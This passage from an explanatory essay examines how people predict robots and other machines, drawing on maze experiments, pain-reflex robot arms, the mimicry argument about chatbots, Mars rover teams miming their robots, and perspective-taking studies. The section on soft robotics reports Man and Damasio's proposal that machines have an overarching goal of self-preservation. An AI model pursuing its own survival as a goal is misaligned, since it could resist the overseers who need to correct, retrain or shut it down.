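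Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described in the instructions as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. They judged which of three marked places it was heading for. Their judgements depended on routes that the dot hadn't taken. If it went around a wall with a gap in it, they thought its goal was less likely to be behind the wall, because the gap would have been a short cut.

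In their third experiment, 23 people saw where an alien had gone before and judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's average ratings when it allowed for a stop on the way to the alien's destination. When it allowed for only a final destination, the correlation was about zero (−0.03), because it always predicted the most direct path.

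These correlations measure how closely the model matched people's expectations, not how well people predict real agents, since the researchers drew the paths themselves. Still, a model with no term for feelings can reproduce people's predictions about an agent's movements very well, at least in a maze. Baker and colleagues leave open whether people reach these judgements by theory or by simulation.

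### Robots with "pain" reflexes

Engineers have built robots with a state they call pain. In Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, pain is a way of interpreting signals from touch sensors. The controller makes a robot arm behave somewhat like a spring that returns to a resting position. A pain signal moves the resting position, changes the spring's stiffness and adjusts the motors' force. Kuehn and Haddadin tested this on a KUKA industrial arm. According to Engadget's *German scientists are training robots to 'feel' pain* (2016), the system classes pain as light, moderate (from a strong collision, for example) or severe.

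This is a very pure form of damage avoidance. An observer who knows which contacts trigger which reflex can predict what the arm will do after a knock, without knowing whether "pain" is more than a label. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* describes one response in which the arm goes passive to avoid making damage worse. Its motors support only its own weight, with some extra damping, so it gives way when something pushes it. The label could mislead an observer who remembers touching a hot pan, because she might expect the arm always to pull away.

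In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. They propose machines that survive as living things do, by homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions such as temperature within safe limits. Such a robot might be easier to predict from the intentional stance, because Dennett's starting assumption that a system wants to survive would be true of it.

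Man and Damasio say that today's robots lack feelings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains their idea that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. But regulating an internal condition can't be enough to produce feelings. A robot vacuum cleaner regulates its charge by returning to its dock when its battery runs low, and hardly anyone thinks it feels hunger. Man and Damasio must therefore also assume that feelings help keep an agent alive in some way that nothing else could match.

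### If experience has effects of its own

Most people assume that their feelings affect what they do, such as when they take their hand off a hot pan because it hurts. If a machine's experiences also influenced its behaviour, an observer could still account for them through their effects. Suppose the delivery robot felt dread at the top of the ramp, and the dread doubled the robot's penalty for falling. The observer would need to replace 30 with 60 in the formula, but she could learn this from the risks the robot refused to take, without knowing that it felt dread.

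The claim that predictive success doesn't *prove* experience is less secure. If only a felt state could produce a certain behaviour, any machine that showed it would have to feel something. So the claim holds only if an unfelt state could have produced the same behaviour. This is plainly true of a robot choosing between two routes, since it only has to add up the penalties for each and pick the lower total. It is more controversial for machines that do skilled human work.

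In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do at a human level (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Most of the public thought it would need experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No task on the list got a majority among the researchers. The researchers are experts on building AI and not necessarily on consciousness, but their expertise is relevant because the question is partly about what computation can achieve without consciousness. If the public is right, doing a therapist's job well would be evidence that a machine has experiences, and step 4 would need an exception.

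In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet process information so differently that only one is intelligent. He takes this to be a problem for behavioural definitions of intelligence. He also discusses older examples involving pain, such as a perfect actor who isn't in pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem so, and who would behave just like someone in pain. These examples support the view that successfully predicting a system's behaviour doesn't prove that it has experiences, because an observer would predict the actor and the sufferer equally well.

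Block imagines pairs of systems that behave alike in every possible situation but have different inner causes for their behaviour. Ignoring those causes can't lead an observer to mispredict such a pair. But real machines that behave alike for a while often diverge later, so an observer who ignores their inner causes may eventually mispredict them.

One of Block's examples is a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords from what people typed. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone wrote that her father was afraid of everybody, it asked about her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Someone who took the program for an attentive listener might have predicted its questions quite well for a few lines, then been baffled when it ignored what she had just said. Someone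 with the list of keywords could have predicted its replies throughout. Inner causes therefore matter for prediction when conditions change, but in this case the useful knowledge was about a list of words rather than feelings.

The philosopher David Chalmers made famous a more extreme case, the *zombie*, which is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. It would wince, complain and avoid wet ramps exactly as its conscious twin does, so anyone able to predict one could predict the other. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable and concludes that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts. If he is right, even a complete physical description of a machine would leave open whether it feels anything.

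Many philosophers reply that zombies are impossible, because anything physically identical to a conscious person would have to be conscious too. The argument about prediction requires only that a route planner could avoid falls without feeling anything, which is much easier to accept than the claim that a person could scream without feeling anything. Someone who thinks zombies are impossible can still think the delivery robot has no experiences.

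### Predictable mimics

Some machines are easy to predict because they imitate us, and the imitation makes their behaviour poor evidence of experience. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) begins with examples from biology. The monarch butterfly is toxic, and predators have learned to avoid anything with its markings. The viceroy butterfly evolved similar markings because they put predators off, so its markings don't give us a reason to think that it is toxic.

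A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on works in a similar way. People who say "hello" usually intend to greet someone, but the toy makes the same sound because its designers knew how children would react to it. Nobody would infer that the toy intends to greet anyone, yet its behaviour is very easy to predict.

Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude from such cases that a mimic's outward features aren't normally enough to show that it has whatever those features indicate in the original. An important range of AI systems mimic the outward signs of human consciousness, so we can't infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would be good evidence in a person. This doesn't show that they *aren't* conscious. A viceroy might turn out to be toxic to some predator, and a language model might succeed in imitating people by acquiring internal states like theirs, but either claim would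 need a separate argument.

In the first stage of a language model's training, developers reward it only for matching human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that if the texts had been different, the model's answers would be different too, even if the world were the same. This suggests that an easy way to predict a chatbot's answer is to consider what a person would be likely to write. If a user says that her dog has just died, the chatbot will almost certainly offer condolences, because people do. This method becomes more reliable as the imitation improves, but its success is not evidence that the chatbot is sorry.

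Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that later training complicates this, since developers also reward models for correct answers and for achieving goals. They still think imitation explains most of why a model's output resembles ours, but say the argument would no longer apply to a model trained mainly by acting in the world. The argument also applies to only some of a robot's behaviour. If engineers made the delivery robot whimper whenever it tilted, the whimper would be mimicry, but its detour around the wet ramp wouldn't be, because nobody designed the detour to resemble what a frightened person does. The detour is still weak evidence of experience, because a short calculation fully explains it.

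Schwitzgebel and Pober think that if aliens built spacecraft, talked and cooperated as we do, we should assume by default that they were conscious, because it would be a strange coincidence if we were among the few such beings in the universe with experiences. A robot designed to copy us could behave the same way without justifying that assumption. We could predict both equally well from their behaviour, so how well we can predict something doesn't tell us whether it is conscious.

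### How people explain what machines do

People seem to rely mostly on perception, desire and thought when they explain a robot's actions. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a wheeled machine with a gripper, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks like a woman. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give.

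The researchers classed only four of the 1,800 answers as referring to a feeling, such as a robot that was "fed up of being inside". They counted between 64 and 74 per cent of the explanations for each robot as anthropomorphic, with the highest figure for Nadine, and nearly all of these mentioned something the robot perceived, wanted or thought. But the coding was generous. They counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because it implied that the robot had perceived the fridge, though people could give the same explanation for a machine with a simple sensor. Shopping and watering plants also give people little reason to mention feelings. Participants might have written about fear or pain more often if the robot had backed away from a fire.

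People can also take the intentional stance towards a machine less fully than they would towards a person. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short written exchanges. In one, somebody said they had eaten fried chicken all day and was told that they ate very healthily. Participants who believed that the reply came from an AI companion were less likely to consider it ironic than those who believed the same reply came from a person. Their brain responses to the ironic replies were also weaker. They seem to have been more inclined to think that the AI had made a mistake or meant something else.

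Few people believe that current machines have experiences. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the probability that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024 at 1 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 per cent. The medians rose to 25 per cent for researchers and 30 per cent for the public for 2034, and to 70 and 60 per cent for 2100. Chatbots have improved a great deal since the survey, so opinions may have changed. But many people were already using chatbots in 2024 and must have had some idea of what the chatbots would do, apparently without believing that they felt anything.

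Trying to predict a machine's behaviour may make people more likely to attribute a mind to it, including consciousness. Theriault and Young describe an experiment by Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) in which people watched videos of robots doing things such as clearing dishes from a table. The experimenters paused each video and offered two possible endings. Some participants earned a bonus for predicting the right one, while others only read the options and watched. Those who predicted rated the robots higher on a set of human qualities that included consciousness and emotions as well as intentions and desires. To guess whether a robot will put the dishes in a drawer or on the counter, people need some idea of its goal, but they don't need to think that it is conscious.

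## How do Mars rover teams use the robot's point of view?

The scientists and engineers of NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission ran two six-wheeled rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on nearly opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. They often worked out a rover's next move by pretending to be the rover. A mistake could lose them the robot, whereas the people who guessed where a robot would put the dishes risked only a bonus. The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent more than two years with the team, and her article *Seeing like a Rover* (2012) examines how its members used images and their own bodies to decide where the robots should go.

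### One set of commands a day

Operators could not steer the rovers with a joystick because a command takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on how far apart the planets are, and a picture takes as long to come back. If an operator saw a rock in a picture and braked, the command would reach the rover at least 6 minutes after the picture was taken. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* (Chiappe and Vervaeke, 2021) cites an estimate that joystick control breaks down once the delay exceeds about a fifth of a second.

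The team sent each rover one batch of commands per sol, a Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. At a daily meeting, the scientists chose what the rover would do. They began with a file called the "skeleton", which listed when the rover had to recharge its batteries and contact Earth, and what time was left for science. Groups of specialists then proposed observations, and anyone could object. At the end, the chair asked each group in turn whether it was "happy" with the plan. Engineers then turned the plan into commands.

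The rover then carried out the commands with nobody watching. Scott Maxwell, one of the drivers, explains in Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012) that his team therefore had to anticipate anything that might go wrong. For example, they needed to know whether the rover's arm could reach a certain rock from where the rover would be parked, or whether its wheels would sink on the way there.

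### Working it out with arms and chairs

Vertesi watched a camera operator work out how the rover would have to move to photograph a target. The operator raised her hands to either side of her head to represent the rover's two panoramic cameras, then turned stiffly at the waist. *Empathizing with Robots* (Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl, 2023) quotes her explanation that her body was "always the Rover". She described her chest as its front, her shoulders as the front of its solar panels, and antennas sticking up behind her.

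The scientists mimed the rover's arm in a standard way. They lifted the upper arm to shoulder height and let the forearm hang at a right angle, with the fist pointing at the ground. Then they swung the arm side to side only at the shoulder, and forward only at the elbow. They also moved their chairs around to try out manoeuvres, and Vertesi saw people use their feet to rehearse digging a trench with the wheels, according to *Seeing Like A Rover*, a review of her later book in The Space Review.

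Simulation works only if the model resembles its target in the ways that matter, and here the scientists created the resemblance themselves. A human arm and a rover's arm both have rigid parts joined at a shoulder and an elbow. By avoiding movements the rover couldn't make, a scientist turned her own arm into a rough scale model of the rover's. She was finding out what the rover's arm could reach rather than modelling a mind, and she could have done much the same with an adjustable desk lamp.

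The feel for the rover's body also came partly from engineering. In *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)* (Clancey, 2009), a study based on observing the team in 2004 and interviewing six of its scientists, mission scientist David Des Marais describes how they first used engineering diagrams to imagine themselves in the rover's space. They did this less as they "began to gain a sense" of its body. By then they had also requested many drives and measurements and seen the results, which had often corrected their intuitions.

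The rover's visual perspective was in one respect easier to take up than the delivery robot's. The rover team saw the ground only through the robot's cameras and in pictures taken from orbit, so they were less likely than the onlooker at the ramp to credit the robot with information it didn't have. They still had to learn to read the robot's pictures, because some came from fish-eye lenses, which distort distances, and others used wavelengths that people can't see but that help to tell soils apart. Before the later rover Curiosity landed, some of its team went to Death Valley, where the ground is thought to be similar, to get "a gut sense of the Martian terrain", in the words of a geologist quoted in Making Science Public's *Seeing like the Mars Curiosity Rover* (2012).

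### A stuck wheel, a stiff joint and a Martian winter

Some team members felt that their bodies were connected to the rovers. One scientist told Vertesi that their right wrist suddenly wouldn't move while they were working in the garden. When they got to the planning meeting, they heard that Spirit's right front wheel was stuck. Another needed shoulder surgery at about the time Opportunity's arm developed a stiff shoulder joint, and had broken a toe just before Spirit's wheel broke. The second scientist wondered about "some kind of subconscious thing" but didn't think any magic was involved.

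These stories are good evidence of attachment to the rovers, but a sore wrist on Earth is not evidence about a wheel on Mars. Dozens of scientists worked on the mission for years, so some injuries were bound to coincide with faults, and people remember and retell those cases. Feeling a fault that the team already knows about may be more useful. Vertesi herself came to feel a posture or stiffness that went with each robot's faults. Someone who keeps her own shoulder stiff while miming the arm may be less likely to propose a movement that the damaged joint can't make.

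As winter approached, the team faced a harder decision about which way to drive Spirit around Home Plate, a small rock formation. James Rice, a geologist, argued for going anticlockwise and remembers the debate as the most wrenching of Spirit's mission. The team went clockwise, mainly for safety. Power was falling as the days grew darker, and the team feared that the rover would drive into shadow and be unable to get out. Another scientist, Nathalie Cabrol, was sorry to leave such interesting rocks but said that if they didn't reach a safe haven, "we're going to die".

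Cabrol's "we" sounds like affective empathy, and the feeling behind it may well have made the danger seem more urgent. But the decision depended on how much sunlight would reach the solar panels, and people have no corresponding sense. A tired hiker can recover by resting in the shade, but a solar-powered rover that stops there may never recharge. People had to know this before they could correctly imagine being the rover.

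The debate shows people recognising a robot's vulnerability before any damage occurs, which the experiments with stabbed and tortured robots did not test. Chiappe and Vervaeke describe how team members learned which conditions would endanger the rover, such as loose soil, steep cliffs, extreme temperatures and a low battery. With practice, some routes in the pictures looked inviting to them and others forbidding. Their alarm was useful because they had learned what could damage the rover, and they did not need to think it would suffer.

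Rover teams could still miss a hazard. In late April 2009, after more than five years on Mars, Spirit drove on to a brittle crust that nobody had recognised and sank into dust as fine as flour. Air & Space's *Our Favorite Martians* recounts that the team stopped driving and spent half a year experimenting with a full-scale test rover in a sandbox. A person can mime a turning wheel, but not how dust gives way beneath it. Spirit never got free, and Pyne's *Life among the MERtians* dates its end to 22 March 2010. This is only weak evidence against imagining oneself as a rover, since the team's engineering knowledge hadn't revealed the crust either.

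### Making the rover human and making oneself a rover

The philosopher Michael Stuart draws on Vertesi's work to distinguish two uses of the imagination. In anthropomorphism, people imagine that a machine is like them. The team described the rovers' cameras as eyes and their wheels as feet, and saw Opportunity as a glamour girl who had never had to work hard and Spirit as a tenacious labourer. In what Vertesi calls technomorphism, people imagine that they are like the machine, as the camera operator did.

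Stuart argues in *Using Imagination to Empathize with Space Robots, Demons, and Other Weird Stuff* that only technomorphism seems necessary for exploring with robots. Scientists have to put themselves in a spacecraft's position to know which way it is facing, interpret its data and decide what it should do next. Anthropomorphism can help unite and motivate a team, and Stuart considers it harmless as long as nobody bases a claim or decision about nature on the machine's imaginary human qualities. Technomorphism is safer, though, because it doesn't tempt people to attribute goals, beliefs or feelings to things that have none.

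Stuart's own example casts doubt on this last claim. A driver whose car won't start on a cold morning reasons, "If I was the car, I wouldn't like to be cold", and decides to keep it in the garage. The decision is sensible, but cars don't dislike anything, so in trying to imagine being a car, the driver has given it a human preference. Vertesi's definition of technomorphism allows for this too, since it involves "developing a sensibility to what the rover might see, think, or feel". People can imagine what the rover sees by considering where its camera points, but when they imagine what it feels, they have little to go on except their own feelings, and the two kinds of imagination become hard to separate.

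Stuart's claim is more convincing in a narrower form, that it is useful to imagine having the machine's joints, sensors and position, because anyone can check those against the machine. This may not involve much empathy. Clancey (2003), in *Don't Confuse Geologists with Their Tools*, objected to press releases that called the rovers "robotic field geologists", which he compared to calling a food processor a robotic chef. He saw the rovers as tools that extend human perception and movement. On that view, a scientist's sense of what the rover can reach is like a driver's sense of whether a car will fit through a gap, which few people would call empathy with the car.

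Stuart supports the claim that anthropomorphism is unnecessary with a comparison to Cassini, a spacecraft launched in 1997 to study Saturn. According to Stuart, Cassini's scientists did not imagine it as having human features. Separate teams controlled separate instruments and fought over operating time and memory, so nobody identified with the craft as a whole. Yet in 2014 a review panel gave Cassini NASA's highest success rating, above the Mars rovers.

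Stuart offers this only as a suggestion, and it is weak evidence even for that. At least one member of the Cassini team did humanise the spacecraft. Linda Spilker told Universe Today that "there is a personality there", called Cassini "her" and imagined it curling up in the night and saying "Help!" The project manager, Earl Maize, explained the mission's smooth running differently, saying that the hardware was "rock solid" and the teams were meticulous.

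The missions also differed in too many other ways. Cassini orbited a planet and never had to cross loose soil. Stuart's two missions were also organised very differently, and Vertesi's *Shaping Science*, a later book comparing two NASA missions, examines how a team's organisation affects its scientific practices and results. Stuart also doesn't explain what the panel was rating. A mission can score well for its discoveries even if its scientists aren't especially good at predicting what the spacecraft will do.

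Even a perfect comparison of this kind would be evidence only about anthropomorphism. To show that technomorphism is necessary, Stuart would need a team that worked without it and did worse. Cassini isn't an example, because Stuart doesn't say whether the Cassini scientists mimed the spacecraft.

### Acting out a robot's part

Designers use similar performances as a method for designing robots that don't exist yet. Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl describe four techniques, two of which resemble anthropomorphism. In one, researchers fixed automatic cameras to household objects such as a kettle and a cup, and collected more than 3,000 photographs. In another, workshop participants used the resulting picture stories to invent an inner life for each object. They decided that a kettle might feel bored in summer and devalued if it stood near the bin. This may help designers think of new products, but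 it isn't useful for predicting what a kettle will do.

The other two techniques involve acting. In "Enacting Utopia", people imagine a future technology and play both its users and the technology itself. One group invented an artificial adviser for business negotiations. It consisted of two bugs, one for each ear. When two participants played the bugs, they gave contradictory advice, which disoriented the user. One of the two participants concluded that the bugs should agree before speaking. A written description might not have revealed this problem so quickly.

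"Techno-Mimesis" is closer to what the rover team did. A developer of a supermarket robot sat on a low wheeled board with one arm tied behind his back, because the robot would have only one gripper. He wore glasses on the back of his head to represent all-round vision and had a tablet tied to his back for communicating with customers. His colleagues then acted out a shopping trip with him. A participant playing a cleaning robot learned how much distance the robot should keep from people. Another noticed that people took a long time to move when the robot asked them in a human way, and thought that simply heading towards them would have been faster.

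Both lessons concern how people will respond to the robot, whereas the rover team wanted to know what the robot could do. A human performer is a less obvious substitute for the robot when the question is how people will respond, because colleagues in a workshop know they are facing a man on a trolley, and shoppers may react differently to a machine that drives at them. Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl present the method as a source of insights and design questions, and report no comparison between what the performers expected and what happened when people met the finished robots.

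The method can also be instructive when the imitation fails. Performers sometimes felt pushed around, ashamed or exposed, then realised that a real robot would feel none of these things. This led them to ask whether a robot needs human politeness, since nobody can offend it. They could notice that their own reaction did not apply to the robot only because they already believed that robots lack such feelings.

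### Whose behaviour were the teams predicting?

Predicting a rover is easier for the people who command it, because they are mostly predicting that it will carry out their own plan. If the team has told Spirit to drive four metres towards a crater, they can expect it to head there without taking its point of view. They are less certain whether the ground, the batteries and the motors will allow the drive, but taking a point of view can't help with these because they don't have one.

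The rovers did make some decisions of their own. They could halt if sensors detected too steep a tilt, which is a simple form of damage avoidance. Partway through the mission, the team also uploaded software called AutoNav that let the rovers choose a path around obstacles. Here the team was in a similar position to the onlooker at the wet ramp. But the team used the gestures Vertesi recorded to work out what the rover could see and reach and how it could move, not to predict which way AutoNav would turn.

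Clancey quotes the mission's chief scientist, Steven Squyres, calling the rovers "timid, easily frightened into immobility by small rocks", and hoping that new software would make them more courageous. This anthropomorphic description correctly predicts that a rover will stop at a rock it could have driven over. But it would mislead anyone who expected the rover to grow bolder as it got used to a path, as a timid horse might, because a rover with a fixed safety threshold will keep stopping until somebody changes the software.

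The team also used software to simulate the results of each day's commands before sending them to Mars, so it didn't have to rely on imagination. The drivers wrote those commands while moving a virtual rover through a computer model of the scene. A scientist might mime the arm's reach in a meeting, but engineers would then check it. If the arm touched the right rock the next day, that success could have come from the scientist's idea or from a correction made using the software.

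Chiappe and Vervaeke nevertheless argue that "becoming the rover" made team members better at spotting what the rover could do. Laboratory studies have found that people attend more closely to information about themselves and combine it more readily. Chiappe and Vervaeke suggest that treating the rover's body as one's own should therefore make it easier to think of what the rover could do. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their explanation relies on interviews by ethnographers and on Squyres's own account of the mission, and that it still needs testing.

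In the conference talk *Seeing Like a Rover*, Vertesi (2019) says that the team's deep connection to the robots is "no doubt responsible" for its extraordinary success and unexpected longevity. Nobody has compared rover teams that had such a connection with teams that didn't. The same team ran both Spirit and Opportunity, so the connection can't explain why Spirit stopped working in 2010 while Opportunity lasted until 2018.

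The practice helped the team work together, so it might have lasted even if it did nothing for prediction. No scientist could take individual credit for a discovery, and Clancey thinks identifying with the rover made this bearable, since everyone was equally present in it. The gestures also gave geologists, chemists and engineers a common way to show one another what they meant. Team members could recognise each other by whether they knew the correct way to act as the rover.

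## Does taking another's perspective make predictions more accurate?

The rover teams had no comparison group that planned drives without miming the rover. To test whether taking another's perspective improves predictions, researchers need people who do it, similar people who don't, and a record of what the other party really thought or did. Psychologists have made many such comparisons of people predicting other people. Research on machines has more often recorded what people expect a machine to do, without checking whether they are right.

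### In another person's shoes

Most people expect perspective-taking to help them understand others. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described tests of understanding other people to 336 online workers. They asked the workers whether test-takers would score higher by imagining being the other person or by simply taking the test. About 68 per cent thought that imagining would help, and 16 per cent thought it would hurt.

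The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, volunteers judged strangers from pictures or short videos. In one test, they decided whether each of 24 faces was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In other tests, they judged emotions from body postures or the eyes alone, or tried to tell real smiles from fake ones or lies from true answers. Some volunteers received no special instructions. Others had to put themselves in the stranger's shoes, "as if you were that person".

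The volunteers seem to have followed this instruction, since they reported trying harder to adopt the other person's perspective and took longer to answer. But they were slightly less accurate. In one online experiment with a typical result, they identified an average of 19.1 of the 24 faces, compared with 19.8 for people without the instruction. The drop was statistically significant in only three of the 16 comparisons, and one experiment with fake smiles found a significant improvement. So the results are better evidence that the instruction doesn't help than that it reduces accuracy.

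Photographs of strangers may be an unfair test, because the viewer knows nothing about the person pictured. In the next nine experiments, people predicted the answers of someone they had at least met, such as a romantic partner or a stranger they had just chatted with. They guessed, for example, how much that person would like certain activities, films, jokes or paintings, or whether that person would agree with various opinions. The perspective-takers' guesses were again slightly further from the truth on average, though the perspective-takers did about as well as everyone else on two other measures of accuracy.

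Across all 25 experiments, perspective-takers were less accurate than uninstructed people by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a small difference. A randomly chosen perspective-taker would be more accurate than a randomly chosen uninstructed person roughly 44 per cent of the time.

One of the experiments came close to testing affective empathy. Some of the people who judged faces online were told to empathise with the person in each photograph, and they weren't significantly more accurate than people given no instructions. This result doesn't support de Vignemont and Singer's proposal that sharing someone's feelings helps us predict what they will do, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because naming the emotion in a photograph is different from predicting an action.

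### When dropping one's own view helps

Four of the experiments also included a question about what someone would do next, and perspective-taking did help with that question. In the story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to a red container and rearranges the room. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. People who know where the violin is tend to give the red container too high a probability, although Vicki has no reason to look there. In one experiment, the average estimate for the red container was 39 per cent without instructions and 28 per cent among people told to take Vicki's perspective.

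This test differs from the others because the participant's own knowledge is certain to mislead her, and the story explains exactly what Vicki doesn't know. Any move away from the participant's own view therefore makes her prediction better. That may not be true when she is predicting a spouse. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them on everything. Couples tend to think alike, so a wife who tries to set her own opinions aside may discard her best evidence about her husband's.

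Eyal and colleagues therefore distinguish reducing egocentrism, the habit of assuming that others see things as we do, from increasing accuracy. Perspective-taking reduced egocentrism fairly reliably in the Vicki test, but in most of the other tests, the views people adopted in place of their own were no more accurate.

A delivery robot differs from an onlooker far more than her husband does, and taking its perspective may well help her predict its behaviour if she knows what its camera misses, just as people know what Vicki missed. But if she knows only that its vision is different from hers, she has a reason to distrust her own view and nothing to replace it with.

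Everyone in the experiments, with or without instructions to take another's perspective, was trying to work out what another person thought or felt. The uninstructed people presumably took that person's perspective to some extent anyway, so the results show only that telling people to do it more didn't help. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking could improve a decision if the person would otherwise have ignored what they knew about others. People may overlook such knowledge more often with robots. Someone who steps in front of a delivery robot may never have considered whether it can detect her, and a reminder to consider this could help even if trying harder to imagine being the robot would not.

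### Asking instead of imagining

In their final experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Before predicting, some people spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. A control group could use any strategy they liked.

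| Strategy | Average error on a 7-point scale | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking worked, which is unsurprising because the partners had just stated their opinions. But they had stated them in conversation, so the predictor still had to convert answers like "I suppose so" into a number. Even people who had asked about every statement got fewer than half exactly right.

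People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. The statements came from a set designed to be unrelated, so a wife who learned her husband's view of the police could not infer from it whether he wanted to live in Paris. Five minutes of questions taught people particular facts about their partners but did not improve their general sense of them. One answer might be more useful for predicting a machine whose behaviour follows a few rules. An onlooker who learns that the delivery robot adds a penalty for slippery surfaces can apply this to every ramp on its route.

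For most robots, the closest thing to asking is to read the specification, look at the logs or watch a test. People can question a language model directly, but its answers about itself may not be reliable. Like the successful couples, the engineer who looks up how the planner scores a wet surface is getting information about the other party instead of trying to infer it from her own perspective.

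Eyal and colleagues also describe an experiment that gives simulation more support. Participants guessed how someone had felt about a series of emotionally charged pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, and others saw the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, although people overestimated how much they could learn from the face. Seeing the pictures let participants use their own reactions as a guide without having to imagine what the person had seen. This worked because most people react similarly to the same picture. An onlooker at the top of the wet ramp can also see the real ramp, but the robot may not respond to it as she does.

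### What people expect machines to do

Levin, Saylor and colleagues (2006), in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, asked 33 people to each read about one agent and predict its behaviour. The agent was a man called John, a robot with a head, arms and legs, or a computer with a camera and a lifting device. In one scenario, the agent reaches for one of two objects, and then somebody swaps the objects' positions. An agent that wanted the first object should now reach for it in its new place, while one that was only repeating a movement should reach for the old place and get the other object.

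Across six scenarios of this kind, people gave the answer that implied a goal 59 per cent of the time for John, 45 per cent for the robot and 38 per cent for the computer. The difference between John and the computer was statistically significant, but the robot did not differ significantly from either. The robot's average is also misleading, because in every scenario people made either more goal-based predictions for the robot than for John or fewer than for the computer. Levin and colleagues suggest that people had no settled idea of how robots work and decided case by case.

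The wording may explain part of the difference between John and the computer. The researchers described John and the robot in terms of intentions but used more passive, mechanical language for the computer, which may be why some readers expected it to behave mechanically.

The group studied this again in *Tests of Concepts About Different Kinds of Minds* (Levin, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2013). According to Vanderbilt University's *Concepts About Agency*, a summary of this line of research, people made no more goal-based predictions for robots than for computers, even when a robot looked obviously human-like. They made more goal-based predictions for a robot after paying attention to a series of actions in which it made choices. Older participants distinguished less sharply between machines and people than younger ones did.

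None of this shows who predicts machines well, because the scenarios have no right answer. A factory arm that stores the coordinates of its last reach will return to the old place, while one that recognises objects will follow the object. Someone who always expects a robot to pursue goals would be right about the second arm and wrong about the first, and the scenarios don't specify which kind of arm it is. The results do suggest that watching a robot choose affects people's predictions more than its face does. That seems sensible, since following an object to a new place reveals much more about a robot's program than having a head and two legs does.

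### Learning what a robot can see

Researchers seldom scored such predictions for accuracy. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) distinguished the question of which mental states people attribute to robots from the question of whether this helps people predict what robots do. They found plenty of research on the first question, but wrote that the usefulness of these attributions for prediction "remains largely unassessed". They recommended tests like the one with Vicki's violin, in which an observer can predict correctly only by working out what the other party knows.

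Thellman and Ziemke (2020) then ran a test of this kind with 155 people (*Do You See what I See?*). Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot facing two baskets, one of which contains a ball. An experimenter pulls a curtain in front of the robot, silently moves the ball to the other basket and asks the robot where it is, and the robot answers by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms viewers looked at just before the robot pointed, and the researchers counted this as a prediction. Many viewers looked at neither arm in time, so the number of recorded predictions is small.

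When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who made a prediction expected the robot to point to the basket where the ball had been. When the curtain was transparent, four out of ten expected it to point to the old basket and six to the new one. So most people assumed that the robot, like a human, couldn't see through an opaque curtain, but they were divided on whether it could see through a transparent one as a human can.

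The robot then did the opposite of what a person would do, pointing to the right basket when the curtain was opaque and to the wrong one when it was transparent. Before seeing this on the first trial, only 26 per cent of viewers had predicted correctly, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy rose to 64 per cent on the second trial and was 73, 75 and 69 per cent on the next three.

The study's design was partly responsible for the poor start. The robot in the videos could not see, and the researchers decided what it would appear to see. If they had given it ordinary human vision, the same glances would have been right 74 per cent of the time. Starting from one's own senses is a bad way to predict a robot designed to differ from people, just as starting from one's own knowledge is a bad way to predict Vicki. With real robots, the method's accuracy depends on how often their senses differ from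 ours in ways that matter.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's perception by watching it. The improvement is large, and most of it came after a single observation. But viewers may have learned something simpler. The ball's direction alternated, so the arm the robot used did too, and viewers could have succeeded by expecting it to switch. They might also have noticed that the robot always chose the wrong basket, without considering what it could see.

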